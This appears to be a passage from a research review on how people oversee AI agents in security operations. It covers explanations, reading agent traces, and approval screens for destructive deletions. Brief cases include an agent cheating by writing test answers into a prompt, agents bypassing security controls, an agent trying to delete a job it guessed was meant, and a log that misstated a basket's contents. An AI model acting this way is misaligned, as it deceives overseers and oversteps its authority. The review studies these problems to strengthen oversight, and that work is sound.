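
The claim that explanations improve decisions often combines several claims: that analysts trust the agent more, use it more, work faster or make fewer mistakes. Trust and use can differ widely. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals. While 68 percent said their organisation used AI for security work, only 19 percent reported a high degree of trust in its recommendations. The survey focused on machine learning tools such as anomaly detectors rather than language models, so the figures may not apply to agents, but they do show that counting users is a poor way to measure trust.

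Rastogi, Pant and colleagues asked analysts which explanations they would find useful in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). They surveyed 248 people with SOC experience, using screenshots of two example dashboards. They also interviewed 24 analysts, some of whom judged explanations written by a GPT model. Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary and clear next steps. Tier 2 analysts wanted to know how several alerts were related, and tier 3 analysts wanted details of the model and its uncertainty. Interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of each feature's contribution, such as those based on SHAP values, during urgent work.

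Context mattered to all groups. Being told that the user had never opened this system at night before was more useful than being told that the model was 92 percent confident. This fits the university study, where the agent's main weakness was its lack of local knowledge.

Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation, then falls when there is too much. They produced it by sorting interview statements by level of detail, assigning each a trust score from 1 to 5 and averaging the scores. They did not give analysts different amounts of detail and measure how their trust changed, so the curve is only a reasonable hypothesis. The preferences of tier 3 analysts are also uncertain, because only four were interviewed.

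Participants were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and included evidence, which suggests that trust can be a poor goal. If a vendor improved a system's explanations but not its verdicts, analysts might accept more of the wrong verdicts. A SOC that measures only satisfaction or acceptance would record the change as an improvement.

Adoption also depends on how well a tool fits the work. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes six months in a company's SOC, where two researchers worked alongside the analysts and built language model tools with them. One tool helped write searches in the SIEM's query language. It became more useful after the analysts and researchers wrote down procedures that the analysts had kept in their heads. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use.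 This is encouraging, but three people's answers can't show whether the tools improved their decisions.

### Speed

The university study measured the time from loading a ticket into the agent to closing it. There was no record of how long the same analysts took without the agent, so the researchers asked them for estimates beforehand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate without it |
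|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30 to 50 percent. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. But people often misjudge how long routine tasks take, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. A5's figures could mean that the agent saved little time, or that A5 used it mainly for complex tickets. All three analysts said afterwards that the agent saved them time.

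These figures apply to the agent as a whole, and most of the saving may come from automatic searches rather than explanations. Rastogi and colleagues report a more direct comparison, in which analysts worked through ten simulated alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. Average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, and self-reported mental workload fell by 18 percent. In describing this test, they don't report the number of participants, how they assigned people to the two versions, or whether the faster decisions were correct.

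The test's measure of trust has another weakness. Participants' trust matched the model's stated confidence 82 percent of the time with the adapted explanations, compared with 64 percent with the basic ones. This is an improvement only if the model's confidence is reliable, because an analyst whose trust matches that confidence will also trust wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

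### Accuracy

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested decisions directly. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm. Each alert came with an AI recommendation and one of four styles of explanation, and each participant saw four alerts in each style:

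- Confidence only, displayed as bars and colours.
- A written reason of two or three sentences.
- A counterfactual, such as a statement that the alert would have a lower priority if the address were not on a threat list. Some had sliders for trying other values.
- A hybrid, with a confidence bar and a written reason that participants could open.

Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

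| Measure | Confidence only | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants worked fastest with written reasons, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions but took more time and effort. The hybrid had the highest accuracy, although its four-point lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant. If these results hold in practice, a SOC should be wary of using a fluent paragraph as the only explanation, especially for new staff.

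The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Each style had only 96 decisions, so the difference between 65 and 82 percent is about 17 decisions. The reported test result is also surprisingly strong. Its statistic, F, compares the differences between styles with the remaining variation in participants' scores. If the answers had varied as much as independent right-or-wrong answers normally do, F would be about 3, which is only just significant. Rajhans reports 18.42, which would require unusually consistent answers, but doesn't explain why they would be so consistent.

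The study also can't show that explanations improved decisions, because every participant had one. It doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, either. If the AI was right 90 percent of the time, participants could have reached 82 percent mostly by agreeing with it, and the hybrid may just have led them to agree more often. Ruling this out would require separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations, since a good explanation should help people reject the incorrect ones.

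Two of the other measures have a similar problem. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. Calibrated trust is high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, so a higher score by itself could mean that people trusted the AI too much. Rajhans calls the hybrid's changed judgements justified, but the definition includes any change after reading the explanation, even from a correct answer to a wrong one. And participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, while analysts in the university study took several minutes and could check other systems.

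Evidence from real use is less favourable. According to Hahn and colleagues, an earlier study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that analysts rarely used an explanation tool deployed in their SOC, and that it did not improve their accuracy. The lack of improvement is partly due to low use, but the result still suggests that a benefit in a simulated task may not carry over to a working SOC.

Summaries have a different weakness, because an analyst may not notice what they leave out. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. According to Banstola and colleagues' description of the results, summaries the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were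 more readable and consistent. This joint approach probably depends on the analysts' knowledge of the incident.

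## Whether non-experts can follow an agent's work

When an agent deletes the wrong emails, some of the people who need to understand what it did aren't security analysts. The accounts clerk who is missing 37 invoices, the clerk's manager and a company lawyer may all have to read the agent's trace or a summary of it. Experiments suggest that people can find facts in a well-designed trace but miss many of an agent's errors, and that they often feel confident even when they have missed one.

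"Following" an agent's work combines four abilities, and a person can have one without the others:

| Ability | Example from the invoice case | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | How many messages did the agent delete? | Compare people's answers with the log |
| Noticing an error | Did the agent delete anything genuine? | Include known errors and count how many people report |
| Identifying a cause | Did the broader search put the invoices on the list? | Remove the suspected cause, rerun the model and compare the result with people's answers |
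| Knowing when one has not understood | Should the clerk ask an analyst for help? | Compare people's confidence with whether they were right |

None of the studies below tested lay people on a SOC agent's deletions. Most participants were programmers or technology workers who reviewed the work of coding or web agents. Lay people would probably find the same tasks harder.

### Finding a fact

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (*AgentGUI*, 2026) timed eight people as they looked up facts in traces. Each person read two traces of an agent doing machine learning research, one in AgentGUI, the researchers' own interface, and the other in an existing dashboard. They answered 14 or 15 questions per trace, such as which files the agent had written and how it had spent its time. Both interfaces contained the same information, but AgentGUI sorted it into separate views, including a chart of how long each step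 took.

Participants answered 93 percent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 80 percent and 145 seconds with the dashboard. Part of the accuracy gap comes from one score of 50 percent with the dashboard.

The time saving is better supported, even with only eight participants. The researchers compared their result with all 256 (2^8) ways of swapping the two interface labels within each participant's results. For questions about how the agent had spent its time, the p-value was 0.008 (2/256), the lowest this test can give with eight people, which means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI.

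The quiz told people where to look for the relevant information, so it tested only whether they could find it. In one of the traces, the agent had to improve a prompt and cheated by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. Someone could correctly answer questions about files and timings without noticing the cheating.

### Noticing an error

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

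In the initial study, 12 participants each supervised the agent on three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and read a trace containing the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. Nine found this material too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result.

The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two.

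The researchers then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

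| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The gap between 39 and 65 percent is only six judgements (9 of 23 compared with 15 of 23). Each display also had its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' written reasons are more informative than the percentages.

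### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. Comparing an agent's plan with what you would have done is a sensible way to check the plan, but it doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

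A reasonable plan is also weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because faulty runs often have one too. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its plan looks reasonable in 95 percent of its correct runs and 80 percent of its faulty ones. A reasonable plan then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50 to 54 percent, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

In the invoice case, a flowchart drawn from the agent's plan would look reasonable and hide the skipped reading step.

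Showing evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display included a screenshot for every point they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but hadn't opened all the screenshots. As in the university SOC, the agent's conclusion could be wrong even when a screenshot was genuine.

Hiding the process would not solve this. Several participants found real errors by noticing that a step was missing. One saw that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child. People using the specification display complained that they had lost context, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other two displays.

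### What the redesigned display changed

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace in a new display. It marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click a requirement to reach the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original trace for four and the new display for four.

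| Measure | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when participants detected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

The counts in the middle row follow from the averages the researchers give for each type of judgement. By these counts, the new display didn't help participants catch more errors. Participants made two more correct judgements with it because they rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new display.

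Participants did find errors about 40 seconds faster (0.65 standard deviations), but even this benefit is uncertain because the 95 percent interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower.

Two features of the experiment may have limited the improvement. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between the displays. The researchers also filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. A SOC display built this way could put a check mark beside "All deleted messages were phishing" because the agent had written so. The mark would be more useful if separate software had compared the deleted messages with known suppliers.

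### Defects that pass the checks

Some errors show no obvious sign on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied such errors with 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the checks don't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, test it and question the agent.

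They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had an outcome, or 39 percent. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Silent defects that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant checked something beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
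| Resolved it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most participants checked the code, but often in a way that couldn't reveal the problem. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

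Someone reviewing the 412 deletions could make the same mistake by opening the first few messages, seeing that they are phishing and stopping there. A better check would look for what might have gone wrong, for instance by searching the list for the names of regular suppliers.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The groups were small, with 6, 23 and 7 people. The beginners resolved two defects in about twelve tasks, so one more success would have raised their figure to around 25 percent. Even the beginners could read and write simple Python scripts. A person who can't read code would probably do worse, but the study didn't measure how much worse.

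Experience with agents had no detectable link to the number of defects people resolved. A manager who uses agents every day may be no better at reviewing their work than a colleague who rarely does. Errors that look normal are hard to catch even for people who know to look for them. The volunteers in the study by Dai and colleagues, for example, missed most of the altered records.

### Identifying what caused a step

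To test whether readers can identify causes, researchers first need to know which steps of a text influenced which others. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a way to measure this in a model's reasoning text:

1. A language model splits the text into sentences.
2. The researchers choose a target sentence, such as the eighth, and remove an earlier one, such as the third.
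3. The model writes the eighth sentence again from the remaining text. The researchers turn off the randomness in its choice of words, so any change must come from the removal.
4. They compare the meaning of the old and new sentences. A similarity rating of 2 or lower counts as a change, which means the third sentence influenced the eighth. A rating of 8 or higher counts as no influence, and the researchers leave out the cases in between.

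The paper's title states its conclusion that readers form a wrong account of how the reasoning developed. Reasoning text reads like an argument, in which each sentence appears to follow from those before it. A clerk might read "The sender is unknown" and, some lines later, "These messages are fraudulent", and assume that the unknown sender led to the verdict. If the model writes the same verdict after someone removes the sentence about the sender, that assumption is probably wrong.

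Like other tests that remove text, this one can miss a cause that appears twice in the text. It also skips the sentence just before the target, though that sentence's influence may be the easiest for a reader to guess. Finally, it tests links between sentences of reasoning, while an investigator would want to know what led to a tool call.

Another finding helps explain why readers may make mistakes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely models were to give each possible answer after every step of their reasoning. The models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the text. Later steps did not change the probability of that answer. Stopping the models once they had settled on an answer shortened their reasoning by up to 55 percent with a negligible loss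 of performance.

Readers are likely to give the last steps the most weight, since a conclusion normally comes after the reasons for it. An agent in the invoice case might end its reasoning with "I have compared the subject lines, and all 412 messages belong to the campaign." If the model had already chosen deletion several steps earlier, this sentence would look like the reason for the decision but would not have affected it. The study did not test readers or SOC agents, so this explanation of readers' mistakes is still a hypothesis.

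### Knowing when one has not understood

People who don't understand a trace can ask for help, but only if they notice that they don't understand it. In the last Magentic-UI study, participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7:

| Judgement | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

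With the original trace, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to ask someone else. With the redesigned display, they were about equally confident in both cases. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. Participants missed only 11 errors with each display, and the 95 percent interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so the true increase could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

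Confidence was no more useful in the programming study. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79 percent) of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve. Learning their results after the first three tasks did not significantly change this.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated the thoroughness of their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the defect they resolved. They gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made their checking seem more thorough. It is probably still better to ask reviewers what they checked than whether they are sure.

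People may also underestimate how often they miss things. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate scenarios of these failures. Users expected the more severe types of failure to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and part of the correlation may arise because people judge a failure as worse if they think it could go unnoticed.

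Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure they had experienced. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology at that stage, yet 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had seen it. Only 5 of 17 said one of their agents had bypassed a security control. This could mean that such failures are rare or that users seldom discover them. A company that surveys its staff about an agent's mistakes will have the same difficulty, because people can report only what they noticed and remember.

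### Displays, warnings and checks that help

Several changes in these studies helped people. AgentGUI let them find facts faster, which leaves more time for judging them. Feedback may also have helped programmers, who resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of their study and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about equally often in both halves but were better at exposing and recognising the defects in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

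Participants readily identified the fault when the automatic checks failed and a comment named the problem. This was partly because they couldn't continue until the checks passed, but a SOC could impose the same rule.

The extra care people take after a visible failure may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive, because the second figure comes from just six people. It still suggests that a warning should appear with the action it concerns, since the effect of a general warning at the start of a shift may have worn off by then.

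The most promising idea for non-experts is to show outcomes and assumptions in terms they can judge. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the lists of the agent's assumptions and used them to find errors. The initial study had no such list, and only two of its 12 participants noticed that the agent in the aquarium task had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, an assumption that affected the price.

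In the invoice case, the corresponding assumption would be "Every message with 'overdue invoice' in the subject line is part of the campaign." An accounts clerk can see that this is false without knowing how a mail search works. The clerk might also recognise suppliers' names that mean nothing to a security analyst, much as analysts in the university SOC recognised student tunnels that their agent could not identify. A lay person with relevant local knowledge could therefore be better than an analyst at catching this type of error.

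A list of an agent's assumptions helps non-experts follow its work only if the list includes the assumption that matters. In the Magentic-UI studies, researchers wrote the lists by hand. An agent that writes its own may omit assumptions it failed to identify. Some participants also worried that a short list left out details.

### Non-experts judging security alerts

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to one of lay people doing a SOC's work. In it, 13 people who weren't SOC analysts classified network alerts as harmless or by type of attack. Ten of them had technical knowledge of computer networks, and one had used intrusion detection systems for four years, so most of these "non-experts" had a technical background.

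ContextBuddy is an assistant that selects which information about an alert to display. It learned from simulated analysts because the researchers had no suitable records from real ones. Participants classified four alerts with all the information, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with a selection they could change. All three versions came with statistics from past alerts and charts of how each feature contributed to the classification.

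| Measure | All information | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Average confidence | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Correct on an alert that a classifier had mistaken for an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The strongest result in favour of better displays is that participants with a good selection were faster and more accurate, and their average confidence was close to their accuracy. In the other two conditions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

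The benefit disappeared when participants could change the selection. They could compare two sets of evidence that sometimes disagreed, and several lacked the knowledge to decide between them. But the researchers always put this version last, so fatigue may also have lowered the scores. Each percentage in the top row comes from only 52 classifications.

Applying this result to deletions would be risky. Hiding irrelevant details helps with an alert if the remaining details are enough to classify it. But when someone reviews a deletion, the hidden details may include the error, as they would if the display showed only the first 50 of the 412 messages. A non-expert who sees only the selected details can't tell whether they are the right ones. ContextBuddy's participants also judged the alerts themselves and didn't have to follow an agent's actions.

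A direct test could give office staff traces of several email removals, some of which wrongly deleted genuine messages. The staff would say what the agent deleted, whether it made a mistake, what caused the mistake and how confident they were. The test would need some correct removals, because otherwise a person who distrusted every removal would get a perfect score for finding errors.

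## Approval, preview and undo for destructive actions

People who miss an agent's error when they review its finished work may also miss it when the agent asks for permission, but at that point they can still refuse and keep the agent from deleting messages. Whether they refuse depends partly on what the approval screen shows and how many prompts they have already answered. Other protections, such as a period during which deleted messages can be restored, still help after someone approves the wrong deletion.

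### From proposal to deletion

A well-designed system puts seven steps between the agent's proposal and the moment when nobody can reverse the deletion.

| Step | In the invoice case | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the action | Software marks the tool call as a permanent deletion | A destructive call that looks routine |
| Resolve the targets | Software turns "it" into a list of 412 message identifiers | A request that covers more than the analyst meant |
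| Show a preview | The analyst sees the list, with the unusual messages first | The 37 genuine invoices |
| Obtain approval | The analyst approves, shortens or rejects the list | A deletion that nobody wants |
| Execute | Software deletes the listed messages and no others | Messages that arrived after the approval |
| Verify | Software compares the mailboxes with the list | Failed or extra deletions |
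| Keep a restore period | The mail system holds the messages for a fixed time | Mistakes that passed every earlier step |

The classification has to reflect what the action does, which may not be clear from the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The classification also depends on where the data is. Ou points out in a blog post that a file deleted from a version-controlled folder can be recovered, but not one deleted from cloud storage without versioning.

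Agents often guess which target a user means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. Anyone who approves an action before the software has determined its exact targets is therefore approving the agent's guess. The approval should apply to one saved list of targets, identified by its hash, and lapse if the list changes.

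### Two approval screens

Suppose the agent in the invoice case had asked for approval. It could have shown the question "Remove phishing message?" with two buttons. Or it could have listed all 412 messages, with the 37 that don't resemble the reported email at the top, and a warning that users won't be able to restore removed messages.

| Question | "Remove phishing message?" | The 412-message preview |
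|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do? | No: it gives neither the number nor the type of deletion | Yes |
| On whose authority? | No | No, unless it also names the requester and the rule that allows the deletion |
| On what evidence? | No | Partly: it shows how the messages differ, but not what the model read |
| Why? | No: "phishing" is a label that the analyst can't check | No |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Yes |

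Neither screen shows why the agent chose these messages. The analyst can still prevent the mistake with the second screen, because they can recognise a supplier's name without knowing the agent's reasoning.

The order of the list matters as much as its completeness. If the 412 messages were in random order, an analyst who read the first ten would have a 39 percent chance of seeing none of the 37 invoices. That chance would be higher if the list began with the closest matches to the reported email. Ordinary software can find the unusual messages by comparing their senders, links and attachments with those of the reported email. The model shouldn't do this itself, since it has already treated all 412 as phishing.

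*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on one line, which technical users can judge but others typically can't. Products also use more informative displays, such as before-and-after comparisons, but mainly for file edits.

The approval screen also affects who gets the blame. If the log records only that an analyst approved the deletion, the analyst appears to have accepted the loss of 412 messages, even if the screen mentioned just one. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users without the authority or resources to supervise an agent can become "liability sponges". The log should keep a copy of what the approver saw.

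### What approval rates show

Most published evidence on approval comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 97 percent of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic article reported 93 percent. These rates don't prove that people approve carelessly, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve.

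A planted error is a better test of whether people check what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a prompt they have seen many times. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster all along.

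The testers also had less to lose than a SOC analyst, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which shows that a tired reviewer adds little as a second check.

Other evidence suggests that people look for ways to avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of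 them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some had both problems). Since all 290 reports describe something that went wrong, they can't show how often prompts prevent harm.

A SOC shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. People may also supervise AI less closely without noticing. In the preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 people could describe having done this, but didn't necessarily recognise it at the time.

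Another confirmation button won't help much if people click it just as automatically. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites earlier research in which interruptions helped only when they made people think. One remedy in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. In the invoice case, the screen could ask how many messages the analyst expects to delete. An analyst who types "about 10" is more likely to question a list of 412. This takes time, so it makes sense only for rare and serious actions.

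### Approving plans or single actions

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Part of this gap may be unrelated to safety, since users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested the effect of plans more directly. Their 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible. Overall, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many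 problematic actions people faced than their ability to correct them.

The interviews and comments in the same study suggest a reason. Having a stop button was not enough, because whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment required their judgement. In a SOC, agreeing on a plan could reduce the number of bad deletions an agent proposes, but analysts would still need help recognising the rest. The study used web tasks, so the size of either effect in a SOC is unknown.

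An agent can also carry out a good plan incorrectly. An analyst who approves "Find copies of the phishing email and delete them" has no way to see that the agent's deletion list will include 37 invoices. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that plan approval can't catch an error in the arguments of a later tool call. A SOC therefore needs the preview as well as the plan.

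Asking for confirmation at the right moments may save time, because an error caught before a deletion doesn't have to be diagnosed and repaired later. Ou reports on a 2025 experiment in which confirmation at intermediate points, just before irreversible steps, cut completion time by 13.54 percent. Of the participants, 81 percent preferred this to confirming every step or only the end result.

### AgentSOC's composite score

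If people can review only a few actions well, software has to choose which ones to send them. AgentSOC, the prototype by Roy and Singh, first ranks the possible responses by a composite score:

Score = α × containment − β × business impact

Containment is how well the response would stop the attack, and business impact is how much it would disrupt work. The organisation chooses the weights α and β, which are 0.7 and 0.3 in the stolen-password test case. Continued monitoring scored 0.105 in that case, far below isolating the workstation or disabling the account. A separate check of the projected impact then determines which plans go to an analyst.

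This example is a weak test of the formula. Isolation had higher containment and lower impact than disabling the account, so it would score higher with any positive weights. It would also score higher than monitoring unless the organisation weighted business impact more than five times as heavily as containment.

The formula also leaves out how likely the attack is. AgentSOC gave its main hypothesis, the misuse of stolen credentials, a confidence of 0.74, but isolation would still score 0.599 if that confidence were 0.30. Reversibility isn't in the formula either, so permanently deleting a set of files would score 0.641 and rank first if it had a containment of 0.98 and the same impact as isolation, 0.15.

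For the 412 emails, the most serious problem is the impact estimate. Deleting phishing messages does almost no harm to a business, so software that classifies all 412 as phishing will estimate a low impact and won't involve an analyst. The mistake that put the invoices on the list would also make the estimate wrong. Roy and Singh acknowledge that their impact scores are simplified heuristics rather than live measurements. Better measurements would help only if they didn't rely on the agent's classification.

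### The explainability-transparency score

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base escalation on the quality of the system's explanation. Their design uses two small neural networks rather than a language model. One earns rewards mainly for stopping attacks, and the other for opposing disruptive actions without enough evidence. The explainability-transparency score (ETS) is:

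ETS = w₁ × Clarity + w₂ × Completeness + w₃ × Confidence

The weights add up to 1, and the score runs from 0 to 1. Each part is itself a weighted sum:

Clarity = α₁ × (1 − H / log d) + α₂ × LocalFidelity + α₃ × RankingStability

Completeness = β₁ × StateDensity + β₂ × ActionEntropy + β₃ × AttributionDiversity

Confidence = γ₁ × Margin + γ₂ × exp(−Var) + γ₃ × exp(−D)

H measures how evenly the decision depends on the d input features, so clarity is higher when a few features dominate. Clarity also rises when a simple formula approximates the decision well and when small changes to the input leave the ranking of actions unchanged. Completeness is higher when the system has encountered many similar situations, when it considers varied actions in them, and when the explanation draws on varied features. Confidence rises with the preferred action's lead over the others and falls as the uncertainty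 of its estimated value (Var) and the disagreement between the two networks (D) increase. The system refers a decision to a person if the ETS is below one threshold or D is above another.

All the score's terms come from the system's own calculations, so despite its name, it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the explanation. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The terms also partly conflict, because a decision that depends on a single feature scores higher on clarity but probably lower on attribution diversity.

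A confident but wrong decision can get a high ETS. Suppose a similar system handled the invoice case and relied almost entirely on the words "overdue invoice", which it had seen in many phishing campaigns. If we invent values of 0.9 for clarity, 0.7 for completeness and 0.9 for confidence, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the ETS is 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.36 = 0.84. If the threshold were 0.75, the system would delete the invoices without asking anyone.

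The published evaluation doesn't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues report that scores are high where the evidence is strong and the two networks agree, but agreement is already part of the score. They sensibly set the weights using a target that includes whether the action was correct, but the target also includes the stability of the system's output, which overlaps with the score too. The system's low false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent on a public dataset measures how well it classifies network traffic, not how well it chooses which decisions to escalate. The share of high-scoring actions that turned out to be wrong would be a more useful result.

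They also prove that such a gate can't increase the number of wrong disruptive actions. This is true of any gate that only blocks actions, even one that blocks them at random, so the proof doesn't show whether the score blocks the right ones.

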